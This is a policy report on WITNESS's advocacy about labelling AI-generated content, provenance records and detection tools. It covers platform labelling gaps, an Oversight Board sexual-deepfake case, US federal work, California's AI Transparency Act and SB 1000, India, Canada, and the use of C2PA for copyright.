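WITNESS's *Public Comment on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Case* (2026) cites an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, in which platforms failed to label AI content 70% of the time. Some of the unlabelled content came from the platforms' own AI tools.

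A mark in a file helps viewers only if the platform looks for it. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns a video posted on Instagram in September 2025. Meta told the Board that it was not yet detecting C2PA records or similar metadata in videos at scale. It relied on users to disclose realistic AI video, and this user had not. WITNESS called the language on detection within platforms in the first draft of the EU Code too lenient, and the second draft only encouraged platforms to preserve marks.

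Monitors of the Hungarian election also found uneven enforcement. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political advertisements for five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April. Researchers also found three pages with unlabelled AI videos of political figures. Meta removed two of the pages, although its stated policy was to label such videos. It responded quickly to problems in general, in less than a day on average and within one or two hours on election day. But Alliance4Europe could not fully check Meta's conduct because the company's public advertising archive does not show which advertisements had AI labels.

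In March, WITNESS warned that patchy labelling would lead to a "systematic bias in favor of labeled content" and affect how much audiences trust unlabelled material. It cited no experiments and did not say whether people would trust unlabelled material too much or too little. Either seems possible, since viewers might assume that a video without a label is real, or become suspicious of genuine footage that has no provenance record.

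A missing label is weak evidence that a video is real if the platform fails to label most AI content. In a hypothetical feed of 100 videos, 20 are made with AI. If the platform misses 70% of AI videos and never labels a real one by mistake, it labels six of the 20 and misses 14. That leaves 94 unlabelled videos, of which about 15% are AI-made, compared with 20% of the whole feed.

### What labels cannot do for victims of sexual deepfakes

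Most of WITNESS's campaign assumes that people are better off knowing how a video was made. That knowledge does little to help victims of sexual deepfakes, because a viewer who knows an image is fake can still use it to humiliate or blackmail the person it shows. WITNESS's February 2026 comment to the Board therefore argued that protection should depend on consent, whether or not the content had a label.

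Such abuse mainly targets women. WITNESS cited an Oxford Internet Institute study of nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, 96% of which targeted identifiable women. WITNESS also argued that the harm begins when someone creates the image, before a platform can label it.

The comment concerned the September 2025 Instagram video, in which a woman adjusted a tight dress and briefly showed her underwear. A user said it was an AI impersonation of a friend, made without her consent. The friend had already closed her account. Meta's systems had flagged the video the day after it went up, and two users later reported it, but nobody reviewed it until the Board took up the case. Meta then restricted it to adults and left it online, saying it had no indication that the woman was a real person.

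On 23 June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It said a label "would not be a sufficient measure" because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images, not only from people being deceived by them. The Board had used the same reasoning in a 2024 case about explicit AI images of public figures, in which it cited WITNESS twice.

WITNESS wanted platforms to presume that realistic sexual deepfakes of identifiable people were non-consensual. The Board agreed in principle and recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexual impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person had not consented. It also backed the separate reporting category WITNESS had asked for, and proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report abuse for them. It did not adopt WITNESS's call for human review of every such report.

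The main objection to a presumption is that platforms might remove images that adults chose to make and share. Meta gave a similar reason for not generally relying on reports from third parties, who might falsely claim that someone had not consented. The Board acknowledged the risk of removing too much but considered the harm to victims more serious.

Under the Board's approach, an AI label could count against a victim. The Board said that if a user discloses that a sexual image is AI-made and nothing in the post points to a real person, Meta may conclude that it does not depict one. That may be right for an invented character, but a private individual may be recognisable only to people who know her, and someone impersonating her could label the image as AI and leave out her name. The new reporting options would then matter more than the label, because a friend could tell Meta who she was.

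## Labelling and provenance rules outside the AI Act

WITNESS developed most of its labelling positions in the United States, roughly two years before it wrote to the European Commission about Article 50. In June and July 2023 it sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and a working group of the president's science advisers. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. In February 2024 WITNESS answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

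### Three principles for American lawmakers

WITNESS built this advice on three principles. Everyone in the AI pipeline, from model developers to the platforms that distribute the output, should share responsibility for transparency, so that viewers don't have to work out alone what is real. The people most at risk, such as human rights defenders and journalists, should help design the solutions. Human rights standards should be part of the technology and the law from the start. Few people would object to these general principles, but they disagree about what a watermark or metadata field may contain, and the submissions became more specific about that over time.

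The NTIA comment, as WITNESS summarises it, presented watermarks, labels and provenance as ways to inform people about how AI tools work. WITNESS's *US Office of Science and Technology Policy Request For Information* (2023) deals more with what can go wrong. Viewers easily miss small labels, and when only some files are labelled, they may assume that the rest are unaltered. WITNESS cited an experiment by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, who found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning. The experiment tested fact-checkers' warnings, so it supports the point about AI labels only by analogy.

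WITNESS (2023) also told the science advisers that a watermark should never reveal who made the content, and that people should be able to opt in or out of provenance tools. It feared that governments could require provenance schemes that collect personal data and use those schemes for surveillance. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023), a US digital rights group, similarly warned the advisers that a compulsory authenticity standard would suppress lawful images from people who lacked the tools or would be in danger if someone traced the images to them.

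Gregory (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, told senators that the law could sometimes require disclosure that AI had made something, but that provenance for media made without AI "should always be opt-in". He said the public needed to know how AI had contributed, which did not require knowing who had used it. If audiences treated provenance records as a sign of truth, he argued, they would wrongly trust a foreign state broadcaster that uses provenance tools over a citizen journalist who avoids them for safety.

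In its *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), WITNESS said that the software, model and version help explain how someone made a file, and that the date and time might too, but that the user's country is unnecessary. It also opposed records that nobody can change, such as entries on a blockchain, because someone may later need to blur a face.

### The limits of detection

WITNESS was consistently cautious about detection software. The tools often failed on content made with generation methods they had not been designed for, and non-experts struggled to interpret the results. By February 2024, its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force had received nearly 30 cases. Audio was hard to assess, partly because experts sometimes had to train a model on genuine recordings of the speaker first, and partly because most models had been trained on English.

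Public use of online detectors had also increased doubts about real footage in several cases. WITNESS therefore wanted journalists and fact-checkers to have access to detectors and the skills to use them. It later supported free public detectors in the EU, but these look mainly for marks that a company has added itself, which makes their results easier to interpret.

Most of the cases that had reached the Force by July 2023 involved crude edits or real footage with a false description, not sophisticated deepfakes. A mark identifying AI-generated content would not help viewers recognise that a genuine clip came from a different war, so WITNESS asked for better reverse video search, which would let people find where a clip first appeared.

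### What became of the federal work

NIST published a draft of its report on synthetic content, AI 100-4, in April 2024 and the final version that November. The draft has sections on testing watermarks, metadata and detectors, all of which WITNESS had discussed. This overlap is weak evidence that WITNESS influenced the draft, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required officials to study provenance, watermarking and detection. In comments on the draft, CDT (2024) described watermarks as most effective for images and much less so for text, especially in languages other than English. WITNESS had also reported a language problem, but in audio detectors.

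President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The NIST report was voluntary guidance, so the revocation removed no marking duty. It did end an instruction to prepare guidance on labelling and authenticating the government's own content, which could have given agencies a reason to adopt the report's methods.

WITNESS continued to work with NIST on the narrower question of how to evaluate detection tools. The agency's "Zero Drafts" project prepares early texts that standards bodies can develop into voluntary standards. In *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), WITNESS asks the agency to adopt evaluation frameworks like TRIED, its own benchmark for detection tools. It also proposes that the standard set minimum levels of effectiveness on compressed and poor-quality media and require fairness audits and representative test data. These requests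 address problems that the Rapid Response Force had encountered, but WITNESS did not specify the minimum levels, so a standards body would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable on media such as compressed audio.

### California's AI Transparency Act

In 2024, California enacted binding rules in its AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The act originally applied to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool.

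According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the original Act distinguished system provenance data from personal provenance data. System provenance data describes a file's authenticity or the type of device, system or service that produced it, and cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. Personal provenance data contains personal information, or unique details of a device or service that could reasonably be linked to a user. The detection tool could show system data but not personal data.

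WITNESS used the same two terms in its proposal for the EU Code in March 2026. California's law is older, so WITNESS probably took the terms from it or from a common source, although Gregory had separated "how" from "who" a year before the law passed. The definitions also differ. California's original definition of personal data excluded anything in a digital signature, which is a serious gap if a photographer signs files with a certificate in her own name.

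In 2026 Senator Josh Becker, who had written the original Act, proposed revising it with SB 1000, which removed the million-user threshold and the option of a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels could imply that unlabelled content was authentic and labelled content suspect. WITNESS had given the science advisers almost the same warning in 2023, but the idea was already common in misinformation research, so Becker may have got it elsewhere.

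Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the changes as a way to keep up with evolving technology.

The leaders of the EU working group on marking had called the two sets of rules aligned, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Both require hidden marks and free ways to check them, but California now requires more information in the mark:

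| Information | EU Code | California after SB 1000 | WITNESS's EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made or altered the content | Required | Required | Required |
| Name of the AI system | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Version | Optional | Required | Required |
| Time of generation or editing | Encouraged | Required | Hard to classify |
| Order of editing steps | Not required | Not required | Required |
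| Identity of the user | Signatories encouraged to leave it out | Not required | Only by choice |

California's disclosure must also carry a unique identifier. The identifier need not reveal a name to the public, but a company that kept it with its account records could use it to find the user. SB 1000 replaced the category "personal provenance data" with the broader legal term "personal information". The checking tool cannot show such information unless the person concerned expressly agrees after being warned that nobody can remove it from copies already in circulation. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that providers also cannot demand more personal information than the law strictly requires before letting people use their AI system or the tool.

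### WITNESS's amendment and the fight over licences

WITNESS (2026) supported SB 1000 in a letter of 17 August but asked for an amendment on minor edits. The bill did not require a new disclosure when an AI system only cropped, resized or converted a file. But even a small crop breaks the match between a file and its signed C2PA record, so WITNESS wanted the system to write a new record linked to the old one. It had reviewed records on major platforms and found that such breaks were one of the most common ways provenance was lost, though it gave no figures.

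The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, omits the amendment. It requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and a provider could argue that a watermark that survives cropping is enough. WITNESS's wording would have been clearer about signed records, but it covered only edits made with a regulated provider's AI system, so the link could still disappear if someone cropped the picture in an ordinary photo app.

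The letter also defended a rule that, as WITNESS read the bill, required providers to terminate the licence of anyone who changed their AI system so that its output no longer carried disclosures. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs objected that this was incompatible with open-source licensing. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, disagreed and published a template for letters to legislators, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026). WITNESS endorsed its arguments that none of the affected AI systems were truly open source and that open-source licences could already accommodate such duties. The widely used GPL, for example, ends a user's rights if they break its terms.

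The companies' objection still held for some existing models. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, grants rights irrevocably, so a developer may be unable to withdraw them if the law later changes. The legislature's compromise gives a provider 72 hours after learning of a violation to end the licence or notify the user. A notified user then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which they did. If the user does neither, or sends no report, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

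This was a partial defeat for WITNESS, which had asked legislators to keep the termination rule as drafted. The notice route can leave an unmarked system running for up to a week after the provider finds out, rather than the three days allowed under termination. But users still have to comply, and the Attorney General gives the rule some force where a provider cannot revoke a licence. Neither version does much about anonymous downloads, because the duty applies only to licensees the provider can identify, and providers don't have to look for violations.

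Other parts of California's approach fit less well with WITNESS's earlier advice. In 2023 Gregory warned that small companies and open-source developers might lack the capacity to build reliable watermarks, which could strengthen the largest firms. SB 1000 extends the Act to small providers but lets them rely on another company's checking tool. WITNESS did not address the change in its letter.

It also did not object to the Act's rules for cameras and phones, which begin in 2028. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these rules require manufacturers to embed hidden disclosures in what their devices record. The Assembly committee said part of the state's plan was to "label a significant portion of real content 'real'". Such labelling could increase the suspicion of unlabelled footage that WITNESS wants to prevent. It also conflicts with Gregory's view that provenance for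 media made without AI should always be opt-in, because a default setting leaves users to discover the disclosure and turn it off.

### India and Canada

India differs from the EU mainly in relying more on online platforms. Its rules for online intermediaries require large social media platforms to ask users whether their posts are synthetic and to check the answers. The rules can therefore reach private users whom Article 50 exempts. In November 2025, WITNESS commented on the draft rules and urged the government to move beyond this platform-centred approach and build on interoperable provenance systems that protect rights.

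The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and kept the platforms' duties. They dropped a proposal that visible labels cover at least 10% of an image. They also require permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism where technically feasible. WITNESS would probably want this requirement, but the government's draft already had a similar provision before WITNESS commented.

When WITNESS wrote to the Canadian government in September 2026, officials were still asking the public how to strengthen transparency for AI systems and their output. WITNESS could therefore argue about what the duties should be, including whether a law should require a provenance record or leave it to a voluntary code. It had come too late to influence the wording of Article 50 of the AI Act.

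### Provenance and copyright

In October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa, an internet governance group, asked the European Commission not to use C2PA for copyright management. They argued that it was designed to show where content came from and whether it was authentic, and that using it to manage rights could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity and safety.

The danger arises because a copyright record has to connect a picture to its owner, whereas a mark for AI content only has to name the tool. A buyer cannot license a picture from an unknown person and may also want proof that the owner is genuine. A verified identity is an obvious way to provide it. If agencies pay only for pictures with such records, or platforms give them more prominence, photographers who withhold their names will lose money or viewers. They would then find it hard to leave a voluntary field blank, and anyone who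 obtains the file may be able to read what they enter.

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how C2PA records can include precise locations and details about creators, and examines ways to connect the records to commercial and government identity systems. Wagenpfeil (2026) proposes linking C2PA records to legally recognised European digital identities so that courts can rely on the records as evidence. This could help a human rights lawyer prove who filmed an attack, but it could also expose a witness who wanted to stay anonymous. C2PA's own list of possible harms, *Due Diligence Actions*, includes copyright trolling, in which people search for possible infringements to demand money.

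*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) sets out ways to sign without giving a real name, from pseudonyms to full anonymity, partly for people working in conflict zones or at protests. A pseudonym could protect a photographer from someone who finds her picture online. But if she wants to be paid, someone usually has to know where to send the money, and a government could demand that information from them.

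WITNESS's position is also harder to reconcile with its 2023 advice than it first appears. Gregory told the Senate that C2PA could let creators choose whether AI companies trained on their work, and called this kind of control critically needed. A "do not train" instruction need not contain a name, so WITNESS could support it while opposing records of ownership. But if the Commission treated both as copyright management, rejecting C2PA for that purpose would also rule out a use Gregory had recommended.

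An EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", meaning instructions about text and data mining. C2PA (2026) replied that its specification had no standard assertion for data mining or digital rights management, and that both were out of scope. But outside parties could extend the specification to add such functions.

As an alternative, CEPIC (2026), the European association of picture agencies, urged the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, an older standard for describing photographs, as a way to express opt-outs from AI training. IPTC fields can also contain a photographer's name, so switching to them would not guarantee anonymity. But photographers who want credit or payment could add their details without making ownership part of the record that AI tools and cameras increasingly create for everyone.
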